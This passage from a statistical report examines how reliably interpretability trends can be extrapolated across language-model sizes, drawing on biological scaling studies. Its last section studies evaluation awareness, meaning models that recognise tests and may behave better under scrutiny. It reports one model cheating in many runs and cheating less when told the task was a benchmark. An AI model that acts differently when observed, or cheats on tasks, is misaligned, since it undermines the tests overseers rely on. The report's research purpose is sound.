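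The two slopes can differ because large species may differ from small ones in diet, habitat and body temperature as well as mass, while large and small adults of one species mostly share these traits. The slope between species therefore combines the effect of mass with the effects of everything that tends to vary with it.

One objection is that adults of many species cover too narrow a range of sizes to give a reliable slope, so the disagreement might be mostly error. Glazier replies that many animals and plants keep growing throughout life and cover a wide range. The average exponent within species also varies by group, at 0.67 for gastropods, 0.83 for insects and 0.95 for open-water invertebrates. In a survey of 642 metabolic scaling relationships, half had exponents significantly different from 3/4, and this share rose to 89% among the relationships that covered at least 2.5 orders of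 magnitude in mass. Wider ranges make small deviations easier to detect, so the rise doesn't mean that the deviations are large, but it would be hard to explain if they were only noise.

Related species are also not independent data points, as the biologist Joseph Felsenstein argued in 1985. He imagined 40 species in two groups of 20 close relatives. If the two groups' ancestors happened to differ in both traits compared, the 40 points can show a strong correlation even though it comes from a single split.

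Griebeler and Werner (2016), in *Mass, phylogeny, and temperature are sufficient to explain differences in metabolic scaling*, fitted metabolic rate for 519 species of mammals with and without a correction for shared ancestry. The best model included the correction in 16 of the 20 groups they analysed. For mammals as a whole, a curve fitted better than a straight line on logarithmic axes without the correction, but the straight line was clearly better with it.

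Language models have the same problem. Venkatesh's comparison of attention designs covers six models, but they come from only two families, so they are closer to two data points than to six for a claim about design. Models distilled from the same teacher are also related. If several distilled Qwen3 models share a mechanism, they may all have acquired it from that teacher.

### Two falling trends that rise when pooled

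An invented example shows how badly pooling can mislead. A researcher measures the percentage of performance lost when the most important head is ablated in three models from each of two families:

| Size | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| 100M | 40 | – |
| 1B | 35 | 70 |
| 10B | 30 | 65 |
| 100B | – | 60 |

In both families, the score falls by 5 points for each tenfold increase in size. But a straight line fitted to all six models rises by 4.5 points per tenfold increase, because Family B's models are larger on average and also score higher for some reason other than size, perhaps their attention design.

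The pooled slope is a weighted average of two slopes:

pooled slope = (share of size variation between families × slope between family averages) + (share within families × slope within families)

Size here means the logarithm of the parameter count. The family averages are 35 and 65, and the families' average sizes are a factor of ten apart, so the slope between them is 30. About 27% of the variation in size is between families and 73% is within them:

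0.27 × 30 + 0.73 × (−5) ≈ 4.5

For a new family A model with 100 billion parameters, the pooled line predicts a score of 57, while the family's own trend predicts 25.

Nakagawa and colleagues recommend a simple remedy called within-group centring. The researcher subtracts each family's average log size from the log sizes of its models, then fits

score = b₀ + b₁·family + b₂·(log size − family's average log size),

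where "family" is 0 for A and 1 for B. In the example, b₂ is −5, the slope within families, and b₁ is 30, the difference between their averages. This version assumes that both families have the same slope. An extra term can test that assumption, although three models per family make it a weak test. The method also can't identify which of the many differences between the families produced the 30 points.

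A single family can contain two such groups if its developer distilled only the smaller models.

### Training the same model again

Training every model in a family with the same recipe removes most of these problems, but two training runs at the same size can still give different results. Trott measured this for heads that attend to the preceding token, the kind that induction heads depend on. The experiment used nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), with 16 checkpoints per run. Using sentences from ten stories, Trott calculated the average share of each head's attention that tokens give to the preceding token, and used the highest-scoring head to represent the model.

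These heads began to form at about the same point in every run, around training step 1,000 (2 billion tokens). The average correlation between curves was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for two different sizes. Any two curves that start flat and then rise will correlate strongly, so the 0.95 is weaker evidence than it looks. But a single curve fitted to all the runs explained 95% of the variation, which is good evidence that the heads develop on the same schedule across runs.

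The heads were less consistent in where they formed. In Pythia-14M, which has only six layers, they tended to appear in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. A researcher with one seed per size could easily mistake such a difference for a shift in depth caused by scale.

Size had an effect beyond the variation between seeds. In larger models, attention to the preceding token began to rise earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. Part of this difference may come from picking the best head, since Pythia-410M has 384 heads to choose from and Pythia-14M has 24. Trott also didn't test what the heads contribute to the models' predictions, so the trend only describes where the heads attend.

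Other heads are much less reproducible. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models in 26 configurations. They ran each 2-, 4- and 8-layer configuration 50 times and each 12-layer configuration five times. For each head in one run, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another run, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. In one 8-layer model, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth.

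The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. The 12-layer models were also trained on more text and different text, so their wider gap can't be attributed to depth alone, but the 8-layer models had a wider gap than shallower models trained on the same text. If this continues at larger scales, measurements of single heads will be noisiest in the largest models, where an extrapolation depends on them most.

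The training recipe also affects how much models vary between seeds. When Bali and colleagues switched from Adam to AdamW as the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the parameters, attention heads in the deeper models became substantially more reproducible, while the models predicted text almost equally well. Two developers could therefore build models that perform similarly but vary between seeds by quite different amounts.

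Broader properties seem steadier than single heads. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven linguistic properties, such as parts of speech and sentiment, and found that the results were similar across seeds and developed along similar paths at each size. Their probes combined all of a model's layers, so a property could move from one layer to another without affecting the results.

### When seeds split into two groups

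An average over seeds can mislead if the runs fall into two groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 seeds at each size on their addition task. At many sizes, some runs did well on the longer sums and others did poorly, with few in between. They still found two groups when they replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

With the same data and settings, some seeds produced a smooth improvement with size and others a sudden jump, so a single run at each size could show almost any trend. The most common outcome changed abruptly at a certain size, but the share of successful runs mostly grew gradually. Using the same seed number at every size doesn't help, because it produces unrelated starting parameters in models of different sizes.

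Suppose that 30% of runs learn a mechanism at the smallest of three sizes, 50% at the middle one and 70% at the largest. A researcher who trains one model per size has a 49% chance of seeing the mechanism appear at a larger size and stay, a 21% chance of seeing no change, and a 30% chance of seeing it vanish at a larger size. None of these results would show the steady rise from 30% to 70%.

The split can also become sharper in larger models. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, for example "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training questions fitted two rules, one based on the sentence's grammatical structure and the other only on word order. On test sentences where the two rules give different answers, 3-layer models clustered around 70%, so they applied neither rule consistently. Most 6-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because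 they had learned the word-order rule. The deeper models were more systematic, but a model's size alone was not enough to tell which rule it used.

The evidence from full-scale language models is more limited. The team took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training. They did this 80 times for each mixture of training text. With 10% of the text drawn from multiple-choice exam questions, the smaller model's runs split into one group that scored near zero and another that scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The larger model's runs all scored close to that level or above it. Most of each network kept its original training, so this experiment can't show how much results would vary if the models were completely retrained.

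### Measuring the same model again

Some of the variation comes from the measurement. Researchers usually extract a circuit from a sample of test sentences, and a different sample can give a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this with bootstrapping in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. Bootstrapping creates new datasets by drawing examples from the original at random, allowing repeats. They extracted circuits from 100 such datasets for each model and task. On average, two circuits shared 56% of their combined connections.

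Circuits from newly generated datasets overlapped more, at 79%. Bootstrap circuits were less stable, perhaps because each bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the original examples and repeats others. The lower figure is still a useful warning for studies with few examples.

Part of the instability comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. The faster approximations that most studies use added noise, often raising the standard deviation above the mean.

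Circuits were less stable in Llama-3.2-1B than in GPT-2 small, and the paper concludes that reliable circuits are harder to find in larger models. Comparing these two models can't establish this, because they also differ in design, training text and training method. Some of the extracted circuits were also poor. For IOI in the assistant version of Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits had only 3 to 12 connections, and their predictions differed from the full model's on at least 69% of inputs. It isn't surprising that such small circuits varied.

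A better method can reduce the noise. The standard approximation, EAP-IG, changes the input in small steps from one sentence to another. At each step it computes the gradient, which estimates how strongly the output responds to an activation. It then multiplies the average gradient by the total change in that activation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change during that step. Suppose an activation rises by 1 in the first half of the steps, where the gradient is 2, and stays constant in the second half, where the gradient is 0. The new method correctly gives a contribution of 2, while the standard method gives 1. Across four models and three tasks, the new method's circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as the standard method's, and often more.

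The wording of the test sentences is a harder problem. Wu and colleagues extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 sentences on subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from one group shared almost no connections with circuits from the other. Méloux and colleagues found 80% overlap after paraphrasing, but they didn't paraphrase the subject-verb task, and they averaged over many sentences before extracting each circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues also showed with their copying task that low overlap doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ. A comparison across sizes should therefore use the same mix of templates in every model and report the results for each template separately.

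### A design that separates the sources

Repeating the measurement on one model shows how precisely the researcher has measured that model, but not how much another training run would differ. Suppose a score has a standard deviation of 6 points between seeds and of 4 points between samples of test sentences. The standard error at one model size is then:

| Models trained | Samples of sentences per model | Standard error |
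|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | √(36 + 16) = 7.2 |
| 1 | 10 | √(36 + 1.6) = 6.1 |
| 5 | 1 | √((36 + 16) ÷ 5) = 3.2 |

Measuring ten times as much helps much less than adding four training runs. Error bars that account only for the choice of test sentences can therefore make a trend look far more certain than it is.

The best design trains several seeds at every size with one recipe, so that as little as possible differs besides size. Researchers can't vary size alone, because training every model on the same number of tokens gives the larger ones fewer tokens per parameter, and keeping that ratio constant gives them more text. They can run both series and check whether the trend appears in each. They also have to choose whether to scale depth and width in proportion or vary one at a time, as Zhao, Qin and colleagues did.

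The Pythia models with extra seeds come closest to this design among public models, with ten runs at each of five sizes. Their checkpoints also allow a rough comparison at equal tokens per parameter. Pythia-410M finishes training with about 730 tokens per parameter, and Pythia-14M reaches that ratio near step 5,000 of 143,000. The match is imperfect because the optimizer is still making large updates to Pythia-14M at that step.

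These runs stop at 410 million parameters, but organisations with enough computing power could train larger ones. Van der Wal and colleagues mention an unreleased set of ten 7-billion-parameter models, each trained from a different seed on 210 billion tokens. Even two or three runs at the largest size would give some idea of the noise, but they would often miss a split into two groups. If half of all runs learn a mechanism, for example, three runs will all agree a quarter of the time.

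Training extra seeds at each size also doesn't increase the number of sizes. Fifty models at five sizes give five well-measured points, and a researcher who treats the models as fifty independent sizes when fitting a curve will be overconfident about its shape.

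## What a curve through a few points can show

Even if a researcher finds the same mechanism in every model, measures it comparably and keeps everything but size as equal as possible, the trend rests on only a few sizes. Standard statistical methods can estimate how uncertain a line fitted to those points is, but the estimate is valid only if the trend is in fact linear.

### A line and its error

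The simplest trend is a straight line, y = a + b·x, where y is the score and x is the base-10 logarithm of model size. The slope b is the change in score for each tenfold increase in size. For n sizes, with x̄ and ȳ as the averages, the least-squares slope is

b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ S, where S = Σ(x − x̄)².

The residuals are the gaps between the measured scores and the line. Their standard deviation and the standard error of the slope are

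s = √(sum of squared residuals ÷ (n − 2))

standard error of b = s ÷ √S.

For a new model at x*, the 95% prediction interval is

predicted score ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n + (x* − x̄)² ÷ S).

The 1 under the square root represents the new model's scatter around the line, 1/n represents uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term represents uncertainty about its slope. Only the last term grows with distance from the data. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes the same effect for training loss, where uncertainty about the exponent matters more the further the forecast is beyond the fitted range.

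The multiplier t depends on n − 2. It would be about 2 if the researcher knew the true scatter, but s is only an estimate of it, and a poor one when there are few points.

As an example, suppose that ablating the most important head removes 60%, 51%, 42% and 36% of performance in models with 1, 3, 10 and 30 billion parameters (these numbers are invented). The slope is −16.4 points per tenfold increase in size, S is 1.23 and s is 1.09 points. The correlation is −0.996, which looks like an excellent fit. For a model with 300 billion parameters, the line predicts 19%, and the half-width of the interval is

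4.30 × 1.09 × √(1 + 0.25 + 2.46) = 9.0 points.

So the forecast ranges from 10% to 28%. With these four sizes, the half-width at 300 billion parameters is about 8.3 times the residual standard deviation. The residuals here are very small. If the residual standard deviation were 5 points, the half-width would be about 41 points.

The next table shows results for other numbers of models, with sizes evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis from 1 to 30 billion parameters. The forecast is again for 300 billion.

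| Model sizes | 95% multiplier (t) | Half-width, in residual standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.7 | 26 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 3.6 |

The multiplier is so large for three sizes because three points can lie close to a line by luck. There is about an 8% chance that s is less than a tenth of the true scatter.

The example at the start of the report had three sizes, with scores of 60%, 42% and 30% at 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion parameters. A straight line predicts 14% at 100 billion parameters, plus or minus 57 points, which rules out only scores above about 71%. The power law happens to pass within 0.3 points of all three scores, so its interval is only 17% to 26%. But a narrow interval from three points is very sensitive to small changes in the scores. If the middle score had been 45% instead of 42%, the power law's interval would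 have been 7% to 66%.

### Spacing, seeds and the smallest model

Lourie and colleagues expect a few well-separated sizes to be far more informative than many nearby ones. This is true if the researcher already knows how much scores vary between training runs. The multiplier is then 2.0, and spreading the four models from 30 million to 30 billion parameters cuts the half-width from 3.8 to 3.1 standard deviations. Adding two more sizes within the original range cuts it only to 3.5.

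With one run per size and unknown noise, the order reverses, and adding two sizes helps more than spreading out the four models. Adding sizes cuts the half-width from 8.3 to 4.9, while spreading them out cuts it to 6.8. Extra seeds at the same sizes are therefore valuable because they provide a separate estimate of the noise, but they can't show whether the line is the right curve.

Some models also influence the forecast more than others. In the four-model example, a 1-point error in the largest model's score moves the forecast by 1.3 points, while the same error in the 3-billion-parameter model's score moves it by 0.1. A 1-point error in the smallest model's score moves the forecast by 0.8 points in the opposite direction, so if that model scores 5 points too low, the forecast for 300 billion parameters will be 4 points too high.

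Small models may be especially prone to such errors. Lourie and colleagues trained models with many combinations of hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that developers choose before training. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations gave a loss close to the best possible, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Poor settings are therefore more likely to distort a small model's result. They measured loss, but a badly trained small model could easily also have an unusual circuit.

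### Circuit size in the Pythia models

Tigges and colleagues reported that larger models have larger circuits, relying on four correlations between model size and the average number of components in a circuit. The correlation was 0.72 for both IOI and subject-verb agreement, 0.9 for completing a span of years and 0.6 for choosing a pronoun. They gave no significance tests.

To test a correlation r from n models, a researcher calculates

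t = r·√(n − 2) ÷ √(1 − r²).

The models ranged from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the original Pythia suite has six sizes in that range. If Tigges and colleagues used all six, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to pass the usual 5% threshold, and only the year task's correlation does. With six models and no relation between circuit size and model size, a correlation at least as strong as 0.72 would occur about 11% of the time, and one at least as strong as 0.6 about 21% of the time. The 95% confidence interval around 0.72 runs from about −0.22 to 0.97.

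A further weakness of the IOI result is that it includes Pythia-70M, which never learns the task and has the smallest IOI circuit. Without that model, there would be at most five sizes, and the threshold would rise to 0.88. The averages also include checkpoints from early in training, when, as Tigges and colleagues note, the circuits are generally not meaningful. If they used plain parameter counts instead of logarithms, the correlations also depend heavily on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, which alone accounts for about 60% of the variation in model size.

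Circuits in the Pythia family seem likely to gain components as models grow. All four correlations are positive, although they come from the same models, so they are not independent. Gupta and colleagues also found that the number of name-retrieving heads grew about fourfold between Pythia-410M and Pythia-12B. But the correlations are far too uncertain to predict how many components a larger model would have.

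### Many measures, few models

The 5% threshold applies to one planned test. With four independent tasks and no real trends, the chance that at least one correlation passes is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For four tests on six models, it raises the required correlation to 0.91, slightly above the year task's 0.9.

Studies of mechanisms often involve many more comparisons. A researcher who tracks 20 heads or layers on five tasks has 100 possible trends. If none is real, about five will pass the 5% threshold. With six models, the Bonferroni correction would require a correlation of 0.98. The correction is stricter than necessary when the measures are related, as those from neighbouring layers usually are, but making no correction is worse.

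Many papers report no statistical test and just note that a score rises or falls at every step. Three random numbers are in rising or falling order a third of the time, four one time in 12, and six one time in 360. So if a researcher compares 30 unrelated measures across three model sizes, about ten will show a consistent trend by chance. Readers need to know how many measures the researcher tried, including the ones that showed no trend.

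Choosing the measures before looking at the larger models avoids much of this problem. The researcher could use the smaller models to select a few promising trends, then test only those on the larger ones.

### Curves that agree until the data end

The prediction interval covers random scatter around a line, but assumes that the line is right. Here are four curves for the invented scores above:

| Curve | 1B | 3B | 10B | 30B | 300B | 3,000B |
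|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 60 | 51 | 42 | 36 | – | – |
| Logarithmic: a + b·log(size) | 59 | 52 | 43 | 35 | 19 | 2 |
| Power law: a·size^b | 60 | 51 | 42 | 36 | 25 | 18 |
| Saturating: 25 + a·size^b | 61 | 50 | 42 | 36 | 30 | 27 |
| Broken power law: steeper above 30B | 60 | 51 | 42 | 36 | 11 | 4 |

All four curves come within 1.4 points of every measurement, but their forecasts for 300 billion parameters range from 11% to 30%. The straight line's interval, 10% to 28%, doesn't include the saturating curve's forecast. At 3 trillion parameters, the top head accounts for almost none of the performance according to one curve and more than a quarter according to another.

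The researcher could leave out the largest model, fit the curves to the other three, and see which best predicts the missing score. The logarithmic curve misses by 2.7 points, the saturating curve by 1.2 and the power law by 0.5. This is weak evidence for the power law, because differences of 2 points could easily be noise. The test also involves only a threefold extrapolation, while the forecast needs a tenfold one. The broken power law does exactly as well as the ordinary one, because the two are identical up to 30 billion parameters.

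### Fits to training loss

Researchers have far more data on training loss than on any circuit, yet they still have trouble choosing which curve to fit. A typical scaling law includes a floor, the loss that would remain however large the model became. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that an error in the floor distorts the exponent. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the exponent of a single power law was about 0.048 with a low floor and 0.074 with a high one. A thousandfold increase in compute would reduce the loss above the floor by 28% in the first case and 40% in the second. A single power law fitted poorly with either floor, missing in opposite directions at small and large scales. A broken power law, steep at first and shallower later, fitted better.

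How the floor is fitted can also determine which of two designs looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared transformers that apply normalization, a step that rescales activations, before or after each sublayer. When they fitted a separate floor to each design, normalizing after seemed to become better at sizes larger than any they had tested, but normalizing before remained better when both designs shared a floor. They trust the comparison near the sizes they tested, where normalizing before was better.

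A single family of curves can contain very different forecasts too. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, studied the law

loss = E + A₁ ÷ (parameters)^α₁ + A₂ ÷ (training tokens)^α₂,

which has five adjustable numbers. They fitted it to four published datasets by the standard method, then looked for other values that fitted the data at least as well. They extrapolated the results to 300 times the largest training compute in each dataset. Depending on the dataset, the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between equally acceptable fits.

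Some of that ambiguity comes from the standard method, which often stops before it finds the best fit. Its fitting error was 2% to 180% above the minimum. But better fitting doesn't always remove the ambiguity. In an artificial dataset, two fits with errors within 1% of the minimum still differed 75-fold in the compute they predicted. Such large differences in compute correspond to smaller differences in loss, because loss falls slowly at large scales, but planning a training budget depends on the compute estimate.

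Kaplan and colleagues (2020) concluded that developers with more compute should increase model size much faster than training data. In the best-known refit of a scaling law, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) concluded that both should grow at the same rate. Lourie and colleagues recount that many developers of early language models followed the first result and trained on too little text. Porian and colleagues (2024) traced the disagreement to choices that mostly affect small models, including which parameters to count, how slowly to raise the learning rate at the start of training, and whether to tune settings separately at each size. The original trend, though clear, partly reflected how the researchers had trained and measured their smallest models.

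Long extrapolations can succeed. *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models for particle physics, fitted a scaling law and then trained five larger models with up to 113 times the compute. The law predicted all five losses to within 1%. But the study fitted the law to 136 combinations of model size and compute budget, keeping the best of several runs for each, and a study of a circuit in six models has far less data.

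### How many models a fit needs

Recent advice gives no single minimum number of model sizes, but the number of adjustable values in the curve sets a lower limit. A power law has two, a power law with a floor has three, and a broken power law has at least four. With four sizes, a power law with a floor leaves one data point for estimating the noise, so its multiplier is roughly 12.7, as for a line through three points. A broken power law can pass exactly through all four points, leaving no data to test it. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling laws, therefore recommends fitting fewer values at a time. It also warns that reasonable choices of method lead to a wide range of fits, with no clear pattern in the differences.

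Using several seeds and intermediate checkpoints can get more information from the available models. Choshen and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026), made loss forecasts much more accurate by including intermediate checkpoints. They also found that several small models can sometimes give a better estimate than one large model, because results vary between seeds. Checkpoints may help less with circuits, because loss usually changes smoothly during training, while a head can start performing a function and then abruptly stop, as happened in Pythia-160M.

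Holding out the largest models tests a curve better than checking how closely it fits the points. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) fitted four types of curve to results from six amounts of training data, then tested them on two larger amounts, 1,024 and 2,048 hours of driving. One curve reduced to a pure power law and missed the trend, and another predicted too much improvement. The other two did well. The same design would be good for studying a mechanism, but it needs eight models, which is every size in the original Pythia suite.

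Four or five well-spaced sizes may be enough to show the direction of a change if the change is large compared with the variation between seeds. Showing the shape of the curve probably requires at least eight sizes, with some held out. Eight is a judgement rather than a result, and a curve with a floor or a break may need many more.

### Kleiber's line and the mammals

Biologists have been fitting lines to small samples for much longer. Kleiber's law first rested on 13 measurements of metabolic rate. On logarithmic axes they lay very close to a straight line, and many biologists came to treat the exponent as exactly 3/4. Painter (2005), in *Data from necropsy studies and in vitro tissue studies*, examined two much larger collections, one of 391 mammal measurements and one covering 619 species. In both, the slope increased with body mass. These are the figures for the larger collection:

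| Body mass | Species | Exponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 kg | 382 | 0.65 | 0.61–0.69 |
| 0.2–10 kg | 206 | 0.72 | 0.67–0.76 |
| Above 10 kg | 31 | 0.90 | 0.71–1.10 |
| All | 619 | 0.69 | 0.67–0.70 |

The interval for the overall exponent is very narrow and excludes 3/4, but that exponent doesn't describe any mammal over 10 kg particularly well. More than 60% of the species weigh less than 0.2 kg, so they largely determine the fitted line. Extending the small mammals' exponent from 0.2 kg to 200 kg predicts a 90-fold rise in metabolic rate, while using each size group's own exponent predicts a rise of roughly 250-fold.

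Painter explains the curve by adding two power laws. The brain and the thin layers of active cells in the skin and gut use energy roughly in proportion to mass^0.57, while muscle and similar tissues use it in proportion to mass^0.86:

metabolic rate = a₁·mass^0.57 + a₂·mass^0.86.

The first group matters most in small animals and the second in large ones, so the overall exponent rises from near 0.57 towards 0.86. The same could happen in language models. If two groups of heads contribute to a behaviour and each follows a power law with a different exponent, their total will curve on a log-log plot, and measurements from small models will mostly reflect the exponent of whichever group dominates at small sizes.

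The curvature is not beyond dispute, since a straight line fitted mammals better once Griebeler and Werner had corrected for shared ancestry.

A theory that predicts the exponent doesn't settle the dispute. West, Brown and Enquist derived 3/4 from the branching of blood vessels, which seemed to explain Kleiber's result. *Sizing Up Allometric Scaling Theory* (Savage, Deeds and Fontana, 2008) showed that the derivation gives exactly 3/4 only for an infinitely large animal, so its agreement with Kleiber's line was partly an accident of treating a limiting case as a general rule. In the theory, total cross-section stays the same when large vessels branch and increases when small ones do. The small vessels occupy the same number of branching levels in every animal, so they make up a larger part of a small animal's network. Over the size range of mammals, the theory predicts an average exponent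 of 0.81 that falls towards 3/4 as animals get larger, whereas the measured exponent rises.

### Changes that small samples hide

A small sample can also make a real trend look flat. Brown and Vavrek (2015), in *Small sample sizes in the study of ontogenetic allometry; implications for palaeobiology*, tested this with 108 alligator skulls, ranging from 29 mm long in hatchlings to 689 mm in adults. They plotted 22 measurements against skull length on logarithmic axes. A slope of 1, called isometry, means that a part stays the same proportion of skull length as the animal grows. In the full sample, 17 of the 22 measurements had slopes significantly different from 1.

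Brown and Vavrek then drew thousands of smaller samples and repeated the analysis. With fewer than 12 skulls, they missed a real change in proportions more than half the time, on average. They made the opposite error, finding a change where the full sample showed none, only about 10% of the time.

Stronger changes could be detected 95% of the time with fewer skulls. Six were enough for eye socket length, which had a slope of 0.74, and 12 for snout length, which had a slope of 1.13. Slopes within about 0.05 of 1 generally took between 60 and 100 skulls, and in one case more than 100. Ablation scores are usually much noisier than these data, in which skull length explained at least 93% of the variation in every measurement.

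The number of skulls needed also depended on how their sizes were spread. Detecting the change in jaw depth took 18 randomly chosen skulls but only 8 spaced evenly by length. When all but one of the skulls came from large animals, as often happens with fossils, detecting even the strongest changes took 15 to 18 skulls instead of 6 or 7.

Brown and Vavrek suggest the term "soft isometry" for a slope that looks unchanged only because the sample is small. Many claims that a mechanism is stable across model sizes may be examples of soft isometry. A study with four sizes can report no significant trend in circuit strength even if that strength halves over the range. The confidence interval for the slope helps distinguish stability from a sample too small to detect change. An interval from −1 to 1 points per tenfold increase in size is good evidence of stability, but one from −20 to 20 provides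 almost no evidence either way.

Small samples can also exaggerate differences between groups. In *Allometry and phylogenetic divergence*, Cardini (2024) used 2,942 skulls to compare how skull shape changes with size among adults of 51 monkey species. Sampling error made the species' trends look more different than they were, because each trend contained its own random error. Two model families with three sizes each can likewise appear to scale differently when their true slopes are the same. If both slopes have the same standard error, the standard error of the difference between them is 1.4 times as large.

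### Whether to take logarithms

Model sizes usually span several orders of magnitude, so it makes sense to put size on a logarithmic axis. It is less obvious whether to take the logarithm of the score too. In the four-model example, that choice alone changes the forecast for a 300-billion-parameter model from 19% to 25%.

Biologists have usually taken logarithms of both quantities since Huxley's work on crab claws. Growth multiplies what is already there, so proportional changes are often more meaningful than absolute ones. Errors also tend to be proportional to size. A 10% error is a few grams in a mouse and hundreds of kilograms in an elephant. On logarithmic axes, a power law becomes a straight line, the scatter is more even, and a few huge animals don't dominate the fit. Pélabon and colleagues (2018), Tsuboi (2019) and Glazier (2021) have defended the practice.

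The biologist Gary Packard argues that fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes hides other explanations. In *Data transformation and model selection in bivariate allometry* (2024), he reanalysed measurements of the claws of 51 fiddler crabs. On logarithmic axes, a straight line explained 92% of the variation and gave an exponent of 1.34, so claws seemed to grow at an increasing rate relative to the body. But a straight line through the original measurements fitted equally well. On that line, once the body reaches about 0.05 grams, claws gain the same mass for every extra gram of body. The data can't distinguish between these two patterns of growth.

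Logarithmic axes can also make a trend look curved. *What is complex allometry?* (Packard, 2023) examined the oxygen consumption of 92 cockroaches. The data curved significantly on logarithmic axes, which many biologists would take to mean that the exponent changes with body size. On the original scale, a power law with a constant exponent of 0.52 described the data well. Adding a small constant to that power law was enough to produce the curve on logarithmic axes. A floor in a language-model trend has the same effect, so a bend in a logarithmic plot doesn't necessarily mean that the mechanism changed.

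Packard is right that researchers should look at the original data and compare several curves. This advice doesn't make logarithms a mistake, and it is often a poor reason to prefer a straight line on the original scale when sizes differ a thousandfold. The choice of curve is also separate from the assumption about errors. Packard fitted curves to the original measurements while assuming proportional errors, and the power law for the crabs was identical to the one from logarithms.

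Language-model researchers can do the same, and can use repeated seeds to tell which kind of error to assume. An ordinary fit to the original scores is suitable if scores vary between seeds by about 3 points at every size, but a fit that assumes proportional errors is better if they vary by about 10% of their value. Researchers can fit either a logarithmic curve or a power law under both assumptions, and with four sizes they should usually report both forecasts.

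## Evaluation awareness as a test case

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Two papers measured how it changes with model size. One reports that it grows as a power law across model families, and the other reports that no such law holds. Both define it narrowly, as how well a probe distinguishes test prompts from deployment prompts (ordinary requests from users).

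Developers rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, but a model that recognises a test could behave better during it than in use. If larger models recognise tests more reliably, their test results deserve less trust. A dependable scaling law would let developers forecast this problem before training a model.

Recognising a test doesn't always change behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that telling AI agents they were in an evaluation made no significant difference to their performance on safety tests. Telling them the correct purpose of the test and telling them an incorrect one moved performance substantially in opposite directions. Some models do seem to react just to being told they are in a test. In a quick experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice,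 2026), adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark reduced how often Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% of runs to 7%, but hardly changed the rate for Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. These results are very tentative, according to peralice.

### How the probe works

Both scaling papers use a method that Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, had applied to a single model with 70 billion parameters:

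1. Take 203 multiple-choice questions that ask the model whether it is in a test. Run the model on each question twice, once with the answer that indicates a test and once with the opposite answer.
2. At each layer, average the activations at the answer token for each kind of answer. The difference between the two averages, rescaled to length 1, is the probe direction v.
3. Take 400 new prompts, half typical of tests and half of deployment, from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD). Score each prompt by how far its activations point along v:

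score = average over tokens of (activation · v).

4. Compute the AUROC of these scores at every layer and keep the best layer.

With 200 prompts of each kind, the standard error is about 0.024 for an AUROC of 0.75 and 0.029 for an AUROC of 0.5. This includes only the variation due to the choice of test prompts.

### The claimed power law

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the method to models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters. They conclude that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size, and that the law makes it possible to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models. Their measure is

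|AUROC − 0.5| at the best layer,

so AUROCs of 0.7 and 0.3 both count as 0.2. The main chart shows a smoothed trend line. The paper gives no exponent for the power law and doesn't test the law on a model left out of the fit.

The abstract gives a total of 15 models from four families. The main analysis excludes the Qwen family, and the paper names only ten other models: five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and GPT-OSS-20B. The total may include Qwen models, although Qwen would then be a fifth family. Only Gemma 3 has more than two sizes, so the other families provide almost no evidence about the shape of the curve.

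Leaving out Qwen is a more serious problem. In an online post about the project, Chaudhary and colleagues say they set out to study the Qwen and Llama families. They excluded Qwen because its signal was concentrated in unusual layers, which they considered consistent with reports that the models had seen benchmark questions in training. But their appendix shows that the Qwen scores also did not rise with size. Excluding a family for anomalous results makes the remaining trend look more general than it is. They also kept Gemma-3-27B, although they describe its layer profile as an outlier and compare it to Qwen's. Gemma-3-27B's signal peaked at layer 3, and Qwen-2.5-32B's at layer 2.

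### Eleven models in three families

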